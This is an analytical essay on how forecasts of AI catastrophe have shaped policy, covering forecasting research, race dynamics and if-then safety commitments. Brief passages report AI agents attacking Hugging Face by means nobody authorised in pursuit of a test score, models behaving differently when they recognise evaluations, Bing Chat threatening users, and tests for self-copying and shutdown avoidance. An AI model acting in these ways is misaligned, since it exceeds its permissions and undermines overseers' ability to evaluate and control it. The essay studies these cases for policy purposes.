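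Sacks's post is much weaker on self-improvement. Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, and Bostrom, a philosopher, were describing what could happen once a system became good enough at AI research to improve itself. Nobody seriously claimed that GPT-5 was such a system, so the close race among companies in August 2025 was only slight evidence against them. Sacks also overlooked how much his opponents disagreed with one another. Christiano had argued in 2018 that AI would probably transform the economy gradually, with many competitors, and this still worried him.

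Sacks also wrote that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were trying to do well on a test that people had given them, so the attack did not strictly disprove his claim. But the agents chose means that nobody had authorised, which makes the claim less reassuring than it sounded. Sacks acknowledged that the state of the race "could change", but he wrote about the doomers in the past tense, as if the question of whether they were right had been settled.

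Treating all these people as one group lets a critic count one person's mistake against everyone. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, did something similar in September 2026 when he called the warnings the work of a "doomsday cult" that had predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s (Townhall, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*, 2026). The passage of twenty years does not prove an undated warning wrong, but the people who gave it cannot cite it as evidence of a good forecasting record, because it has not been tested.

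### Whether false alarms make people ignore later ones

The *cry-wolf effect* is the belief that false alarms ruin the credibility of later warnings. Tornado warnings are a good test of it because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and about three in four are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004 by their *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other causes, they found that areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, had 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

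Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) came closer by asking people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. In counties with higher false-alarm ratios, people were less likely to have protected themselves. But a county's ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and nearly two-thirds rated them as rare or almost unknown in their area. False alarms seem unlikely to have destroyed people's trust if people had barely noticed them. Trainor and colleagues advised considerable caution about the result and noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect.

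Later studies disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm ratio and whether its residents took action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take action, the opposite of what the cry-wolf theory predicts. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who perceived more errors trusted the Weather Service less and said they would be less likely to respond, though they were asked only about a hypothetical warning.

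People who stay put after a warning may not be complacent. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that hit Georgia on the same day in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Neither of the two mobile-home parks where most of the victims died had a storm shelter.

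Forecasters can also lose trust by giving too few warnings. Nautilus describes a 2023 online experiment in which people received ten seasonal forecasts and decided each time how much to spend on protection. Compared with people who received accurate forecasts, those who often received false alarms spent less. Those whose forecasts often missed a dangerous season spent more, even when a safe season was forecast, because they had stopped believing the forecasts. If this carries over to AI, officials who say there is nothing to fear also risk their credibility.

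There are good reasons to doubt that the cry-wolf effect found in tornado studies fully carries over to AI. A tornado warning comes from one agency, and people learn within about an hour whether it was right. They also decide for themselves whether to take cover. Warnings about AI catastrophe come from many people and may go unresolved for decades, and legislators decide whether to act on them. The tornado studies make a cry-wolf effect plausible for AI, but they don't support the common assumption that one failed warning will make everyone ignore the next.

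### The Lighthill report

A forecast that a technology will disappoint can also change policy. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence. Lighthill, a leading expert on the flow of fluids, had not worked on AI. In his report, which the council published in 1973, he complained that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised.

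Lighthill was pessimistic because programs of the time solved small puzzles by searching through possible moves, and the number of possibilities grows explosively as a problem gets larger. If each step offers ten choices, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences, and a twenty-step problem has a hundred billion billion. A method that worked in a world of toy blocks could therefore be useless in a real factory. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in using computers to study the brain, but little in the general-purpose robot research that was supposed to connect them.

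The council then cut its support for AI, and the research survived in only a few British universities. Ten years later the government reversed course because ministers were alarmed by an ambitious programme Japan had announced. The new Alvey programme put about £350 million of public and private money into advanced computing, including AI.

Lighthill's inquiry is probably the clearest case in AI of a sceptical assessment followed by a funding cut, but the assessment was not the only cause. The historian Jon Agar examined the records in a 2020 article and found that the council had steered the supposedly independent inquiry at the start. American funding agencies also became less generous in those years, partly because Congress wanted military money spent on military needs. Lighthill was also reacting to overconfident forecasts of AI progress, such as the promise that a computer would be chess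 champion within ten years.

Lighthill was right about the programs of 1973, but he inferred too much from them about what later methods could do. The British government was deciding whether to pay for AI research, so underestimating the technology slowed its development. By contrast, a government that underestimates AI now is more likely to postpone rules while companies continue the research with their own money.

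### The claim that progress had stalled

GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Within days of its release, The New Yorker published an article in which the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proved wrong.

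One disappointing product could not prove Krishnan's conclusion. It gave people who had expected AGI in 2027 reason to move the date back somewhat, but nobody had shown in August 2025 that AGI was far away. Events since then have gone against the conclusion. Mythos appeared eight months later, and by the autumn of 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, although AGI may still be far away.

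The stall did not cause the administration's opposition to regulation. Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, and the Senate had rejected the ban on state laws in July, before anyone outside OpenAI and its testers had used GPT-5. Sacks's later statements also suggest that the forecast was not driving the policy:

- In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that pessimism about AI was a "self-inflicted injury" and that state laws could cost America the race, according to Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*.
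- In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He accepted that there were risks but held the companies responsible for managing them, as reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.
- In November he predicted that a federal department of AI would lead to a surveillance state "turbocharged by superintelligence", Freedom Bunker reports.

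In August 2025 Sacks called AGI "overhyped". He may since have become more impressed with the technology, but by late 2026 the administration was using "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term alone is weak evidence of that. He opposed new rules throughout, and one of his reasons never depended on how fast AI improved. He has consistently feared that governments would use control over AI for censorship, and that fear grows if the technology becomes more powerful.

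People who doubt that AGI is near can still favor acting now. Marcus thought forecasts of AGI within two or three years did not "even pass the sniff test", and he listed a dozen or so things language models still did badly. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that society should work much harder on safety because even ten or twenty years is not a long time to prepare.

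### How an early date can justify racing

If officials believe that AGI will arrive in two years, those who mainly fear losing control of it will want to slow down, because two years is too short to make it safe. Those who mainly fear China will want to speed up, because a rival that is a year ahead when AGI arrives might never lose its lead. Forecasting a later date would weaken both arguments.

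Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined the two arguments in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence. He wanted the US government to take charge of AGI development, keep its secrets from China and build a big enough lead to leave some time for safety work.

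Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Unlike the earlier proposal, the recommendation did not include time for safety. The commission offered little evidence that AGI was close or that China's government was making a comparable effort. A year later, Congress had not created such a programme.

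Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read one of these forecasts. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, which was written partly as a warning against racing. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI. His view predated the scenario. In February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

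Competition with China did not begin with forecasts of AGI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The first broad export controls on AI chips followed in October, the month before ChatGPT appeared, and officials justified them mainly by citing China's military use of computing.

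The expectation that powerful AI would arrive soon became an argument for keeping export controls on chips. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips, so denying them to China could decide who had it. That July, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said Nvidia could sell some of its weaker chips to China because he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. That plan makes sense for a commercial contest lasting decades, but it would be strange for someone who expected the decisive system within two years. The expected date seems to matter more for how governments compete over AI than for whether they compete.

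Sacks did not believe that AGI was imminent, but he told CBS News in September 2026 that if the United States paused, the Chinese would "race ahead". The ordinary economic and military uses of AI are enough to make a government want to lead, so a government that stopped expecting AGI soon might still race.

Marcus argues that by predicting that AGI was near, forecasters gave free publicity to the companies they feared and convinced the White House that language models were vital to national survival. He quotes no official who changed course for this reason, and the companies were advertising the same prospect much more widely. His argument is most convincing when applied to investors and the press, who had to be persuaded that AI was worth the money.

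The American fear of a "missile gap" is a better-documented case from another field. In the late 1950s some official estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few. Kennedy's government still went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles. The false estimates had helped start the build-up, but it continued after they were corrected because by then the armed forces, the manufacturers and Congress had other reasons to support it.

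### Whether audiences reward certainty

If people believe confident advisers more readily, overconfident forecasters will have more influence than their accuracy justifies. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested this in 2004 with two invented financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One was well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more. Price and Stone called this the *confidence heuristic*, the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge.

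Giving more weight to confident forecasters is reasonable when their confidence comes from knowing more, but it fails when they differ in how easily they become confident, as AI forecasters do.

In eleven studies published in 2018, with 4,806 participants, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested whether people dislike uncertain advice. They separated the confidence of the adviser from the certainty of the advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants picked the one who gave uncertain advice more often than the one who claimed certainty.

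Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues found something similar for trust. In five experiments published in 2020, one of them on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, less than saying in words that there was some uncertainty. But these figures were about the present, and people may react differently to a forecast that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2080.

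A mistake can damage a confident adviser's credibility, but only if people find out about it. In a 2007 experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors at first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. After learning that both had made an error, they found the confident witness less credible, provided that the other had been hesitant about the detail she got wrong. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun reported in 2013 that confident advisers who proved inaccurate also received low ratings. But when participants had to pay to learn an adviser's record, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in checking the records of the most confident ones.

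None of these studies involved AI or legislators. If their results apply here, the last one is the most worrying. Forecasts about AI often lack a date or a clear test, and few politicians have time to look up who predicted what, so a forecaster can be repeatedly wrong about danger or safety and lose little influence.

### Charles Manski and "incredible certitude"

Official analysts can hide uncertainty even when they don't want to alarm or reassure anyone. The economist Charles Manski calls this *incredible certitude*, meaning exact conclusions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. In a 2011 article he distinguished several forms, two of which are especially relevant here.

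*Conventional certitude* is a figure that people agree to treat as exact. Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. In March 2010 it told Congress that the proposed health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The actual effect depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would react to a complicated law, but the office gave a single number without a range. Politicians and newspapers repeated it as fact.

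*Dueling certitudes* are exact answers that contradict each other. In the 1990s two research organisations studied how to reduce cocaine use in the United States. One found that treating heavy users was the best value for money, and the other favoured stopping the drug near its source. A committee that Manski chaired concluded that neither study was a sound basis for policy. Each study's firm answer depended on assumptions that were not used in the other.

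Some AI forecasters are certain that AGI is a few years away, and others are certain that it is not. A legislator who hears both may choose the expert who supports what their party already wants. If both experts gave ranges of dates, the legislator might see that the ranges overlap and that some measures would make sense under either forecast.

Analysts often defend single figures by saying that politicians demand them. Manski repeats a story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The story may not be true, but the pressure it describes is real. Manski answers that a false number does not remove the uncertainty and leaves the politician unprepared when events turn out differently. He supports this with reasoning and individual cases, but showing how often missing ranges led to worse laws would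 require comparing decisions made with and without stated ranges.

### The warner's dilemma

Someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe has to decide how firmly to say so. A hedged warning may be ignored now, but an overstated one may damage the author's credibility later. To illustrate how much, suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated or to be guessing, and that events predicted by a guesser happen half the time. The table gives the listener's updated probability that the forecaster is well calibrated after one forecast.

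| Stated chance of the event | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 17% |
| 60% | 55% | 44% |

A forecaster who says 90% gains moderately if right and loses heavily if wrong, while one who says 60% has little to gain or lose. This favours honest hedging only if the listener remembers the forecast and checks it.

People who warn about AI can avoid being proven wrong by being as vague as Christiano was about his "reasonable chance" of disaster, and a vague warning can still attract plenty of attention. This encourages forecasts that nobody can score, which makes it harder to decide whom to believe. Forecasts of extinction have a further problem, because a forecaster can be discredited for being wrong but nobody would be left to credit one who was right.

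Overstatement can harm other people as well as the person who overstates. If one researcher predicts disaster within six months and it doesn't come, Sacks or Sankar can cite the failed forecast against a colleague who never agreed with it. Someone who wants attention may therefore exaggerate more than is good for the group. Sceptics can harm each other in the same way, since an official who declares the danger imaginary makes it harder for a careful sceptic to be heard after the next incident.

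The experiments by Gaertig and Simmons suggest a partial solution. Someone warning about AI risk can speak firmly about what is known, such as what the agents did to Hugging Face, and give a number or a range for what is uncertain. Saying "I put this at 10%, for these reasons" should reduce trust less than saying "we can't be sure". It is still likely to make a weaker headline than a prediction of doom, and the experiments did not test whether newspapers would print it.

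People who warn about AI risk can also ask for measures that would be useful even if their forecasts were wrong. Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director when it withheld GPT-2, and he later co-founded Anthropic. Looking back in 2024, he had become much more cautious about giving governments power over AI because he thought they would never give it back, according to Willison (2024). But he stood by the original announcement's recommendation that governments systematically monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society. The feared misuse of GPT-2 did not happen in 2019, but a government that had started monitoring that year would have had several years' practice by the time ChatGPT appeared.

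## Whether estimates of the chance of catastrophe should guide policy

A government needs a probability of harm to compare with the action threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can supply one for AI. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they think governments should not use the results. Their critics reply that a government that refuses to estimate the danger still acts on an unstated estimate.

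### A duty to give reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and if its reason is a probability, the forecaster has to be able to explain where the probability came from. People who publish odds on a horse race don't have to explain them, because readers are free to ignore them. The argument rests on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. The ban would hurt the people and companies who wanted to use those models, and the government would have to persuade them that a speculative danger justified it.

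They then argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record, and that none of these can justify a probability of extinction by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and using different data might change the estimate by 20%. Such a set of past cases is called a *reference class*, and AI catastrophe has no good one. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in estimating how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

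Even plentiful data can give unreliable estimates for events far outside their range. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended the trend from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that would kill everyone, and got a chance of 3 in a billion over fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate very seriously, because a slight downward bend in the trend would make the true figure at least a thousand times smaller.

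A theory can sometimes support an estimate when there are no past cases to count. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this doesn't address whether people could control it.

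### Whether a good record would help

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Forecasters who cannot explain their estimates might still ask people to trust them on their track record. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who are forecasting researchers themselves, concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

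Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on statistical grounds, that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They consider two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Their forecasts are graded with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score, two common scoring rules. Each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or a hundred million under the logarithmic score, before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring better.

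This overstates the difficulty, which comes mostly from luck, because one forecaster may happen to get easier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, which would make up about 1,000 of those forecasts. A tournament of only rare events could therefore detect the habit with about 1,000 questions. The lack of a reference class remains the more serious objection, because a forecaster who did well on 1,000 rare events, such as earthquakes and bank failures, might still be no good at judging AI.

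The essay also suggests that scoring rules lead uncertain forecasters to report high figures. Someone who cannot decide between 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is fifty times the lower figure. But the average is the right number for a government comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss.

### What forecasters and other critics reply

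Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered the essay soon after it appeared. She accepts that AI has no clear reference class but says the same of many dangers that governments have to plan for, including nuclear escalation. Forecasters can still be useful on unusual events. In December 2021, while commentators were publishing confident and contradictory answers, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The site's combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before Russia invaded.

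That supports forecasting in general, but it is weak evidence that forecasters can estimate the chance of extinction. The forecasters could read daily reports of troop movements, and they learned within weeks whether they were right.

Hickman also argues that numbers are clearer than words, since one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 10% and another to mean one in a million. Her example is an imaginary sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive cyberattack using AI, and would raise that estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The error supports her argument better than the example does, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk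 "negligible".

Narayanan and Kapoor also use numerical estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, which implies a limit near 0.015%.

A reader commenting below the essay asked how it can say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The essay leaves that argument for later and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. For the same reason, it leaves out ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is defensible as a rule about who has to argue first, but it does not make a low estimate more accurate, and it overlooks the people who would be exposed to the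 danger. They have not agreed to that danger either, and a government that lets a company run a serious risk with their lives also owes them an explanation.

Some critics argue that a government that refuses to estimate the chance of a catastrophe still acts on an implicit estimate. If it rejects a measure that costs 50 and is certain to work against a possible loss of 1,000, it is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 5%. But the government may doubt that the measure would work or think that it violates people's rights, in which case the rejection reveals little about how likely it considers the danger. If ministers stated their estimate, the public could at least see which of these reasons they were relying on.

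These replies are convincing against the idea that a government can set probability aside, but less so against the narrower complaint that an invented 10% gives a policy more authority than it deserves. A government could partly satisfy both sides by publishing a range, the reasons for it and the names of the experts who disagree.

### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known estimates come from the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the most careful exercise of its kind, give the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

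| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The typical expert saw about eight times as much risk as the typical superforecaster, and the range within each group was wider than the gap between the medians. The participants also made these estimates four years ago, before ChatGPT came out, and both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

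Some of the difference in estimates may have little to do with AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that a general outlook affected all three. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every danger.

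The participants in Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' (2025) study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had months to persuade one another and could win money if they succeeded, but few changed their minds. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, since nobody would be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for decades. In support of this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

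The format of the question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. titotal describes a survey in which the institute asked 912 American college graduates for the same probability as a percentage, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. People tend to stay close to numbers they already have in mind, and at least one of the two formats must have produced a very inaccurate answer. An institute employee commented that experts and superforecasters would probably be less affected, but this survey covered only the public.

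### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. Its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, so they did not represent AI researchers in general.

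At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

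Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. The worried side's median estimate of when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

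The organisers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A government that waits for the experts to agree may therefore wait a long time.

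But some of the sceptics did not think their low estimates were a reason to relax. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. A simple calculation can show that this second view is right only for some policies.

### Measures that pass at every estimate

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and respected advisers put its probability anywhere from 0.5% to 20%. One measure costs 1 and another costs 50. For now, assume that either would prevent the catastrophe completely. The table gives the average gain from each measure used alone, after subtracting its cost.

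| Probability of catastrophe | Average loss prevented | Gain from the measure costing 1 | Gain from the measure costing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | −45 |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | −30 |
| 5% | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 199 | 150 |

The measure costing 1 is worth taking at every estimate in the table, and would narrowly be worth taking even at the 0.12% that the institute's sceptics settled on. A government would be wasting time if it argued about the probability before adopting it. The measure costing 50 is worth taking only above 5%, so the answer there depends on which advisers are right, and the sceptic who wanted the same response at 1% and 25% would be wrong.

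However, cheap measures rarely prevent a whole catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, the measure costing 1 is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a fifth of the loss. Suppose it prevents a quarter. It is still worthwhile at every estimate, but people would disagree about whether to add a more expensive measure. Someone who believes the 20% estimate expects a loss of 150 to remain and would pay another 50 to remove it. Someone who believes the 0.5% estimate expects a loss of less than 4 to remain and would not.

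Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". The last condition is stricter than requiring a policy to be worthwhile at a 0.5% risk, because the policy must have some other benefit. Fixing security flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations would meet it, since criminals already attack that software. But a reader of the essay asked whether governments should also choose policies that would be adequate if the risk turned out to be high. Policies that meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition might fall far short of what a 20% risk called for, and they would certainly not include a ban on superintelligence.

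### Commitments that depend on what a model can do

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a burdensome step only if a specific event happens first. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until it has safeguards that outside testers cannot break. The automatic rules in the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks work the same way. People who disagree about when a danger will appear can agree in advance on what to do if it does.

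In the invented example, suppose the measure costing 50 would take effect only if tests showed that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. An alarmed adviser sees a 50% chance of that result and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it occurs, which makes 20% overall. A sceptic puts the chances at 2.5% and 20%, which makes 0.5%. Although their overall estimates differ by a factor of forty, both think a positive test would put the danger well above 5%, so both can support the rule today.

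A second sceptic might also arrive at 0.5%, but by giving the positive test a 50% chance and a catastrophe afterwards only 1%. This sceptic would not support the rule, because even after a positive test the danger would seem too small to justify spending 50. On general ability, the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics were more like this one, since they expected very powerful AI but mostly did not expect it to destroy humanity. They said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds, though theoretical arguments had not. A commitment meant to win over sceptics should therefore probably depend on evidence that models resist control, not on their results in tests of general ability.

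If-then commitments can fail even when everyone supports them. A company may set the trigger so late that a model becomes dangerous before reaching it. Tests may also miss a dangerous ability. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that evaluations before release do not always predict how a system will behave in use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that systems can alter their behaviour depending on context. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could stay below any trigger. A statement about the same report, carried by AAP, called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

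Companies can also abandon a commitment. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Stopping alone might only help a less careful rival. But a company makes such a promise because it expects pressure to break it, and competition in this industry was foreseeable.

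A law could make triggers harder to abandon, provided someone outside the company sets them and checks the results. A law requiring each company to follow its own framework would not achieve this if the company could still rewrite that framework.

### The evidence dilemma

Triggers and cheap precautions depend on evidence, but evidence about the risks of AI emerges more slowly than new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

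The dilemma is less severe for some rules than for others. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, separate *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because many of these rules produce the missing evidence.

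They list fifteen such measures. Developers would register their most powerful models with the government, report serious incidents promptly, pay for independent risk assessments and record how they would shut a system down. Courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents may help the other side in a lawsuit. A company with no duty to keep records is therefore legally safer if it doesn't know about the dangers, and comparing records addresses that incentive.

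To see what evidence is worth in the invented example, suppose a government thinks the advisers who say 0.5% and those who say 20% are equally likely to be right. If it has to decide now, it should take the measure costing 50, for an average gain of 52.5. If it could first find out which advisers were right, it would take the measure only when the danger was 20%, and the average gain would rise to 75. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 22.5 for the answer, assuming that no catastrophe happened in the meantime. The whole benefit comes from avoiding an unnecessary measure, so sceptics have as much reason as anyone to support gathering the evidence.

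Answering one of the best questions the institute found would close only a twentieth of the gap between the two sides, so a year of incident reports will not do much better. Reports of small failures may also be poor evidence about a much more capable system, and a register with no incidents could make people feel safer than they should. Incident reporting is still cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it improves decisions only slightly.

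### Whether demands for evidence serve delay

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan, called for AI policy to rest on scientific understanding. They wrote that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. Governor Newsom used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047. In December 2024 the investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the *marginal risk*, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of other computer systems.

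Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of evidence is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. Researchers can measure insults in a chatbot's replies more easily than slow changes in society, and they cannot measure something that has never happened. Companies also hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, for example, Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

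Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco industry and its allies asked for more research for decades, as did opponents of action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print a quotation from a letter against SB 1047 beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 argument against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are strikingly similar, but the similarity proves less than Casper and colleagues suggest, because people may say the evidence for a danger is thin either to hide the danger or because the evidence really is thin.

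Their complaint about conflicts of interest is fair. Five of the seventeen researchers, including a vice-president at Meta, had ties to AI companies that the original article did not mention. The article later included a note that some of its authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but they do not make the argument wrong, just as Anthropic's profits do not make its warnings false.

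The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Even in 2024 Bommasani's group supported incident reporting and a register of models, although Casper and colleagues complained that the group gave regulators no particular role in either. The whole group has since recommended that governments require the large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. It has also acknowledged that the tobacco and oil industries used calls for evidence to prevent action. The two sides still disagree about whether governments should impose strict limits before the evidence is in. The disagreement about probabilities matters here because the case for a costly limit depends on how large the danger is.

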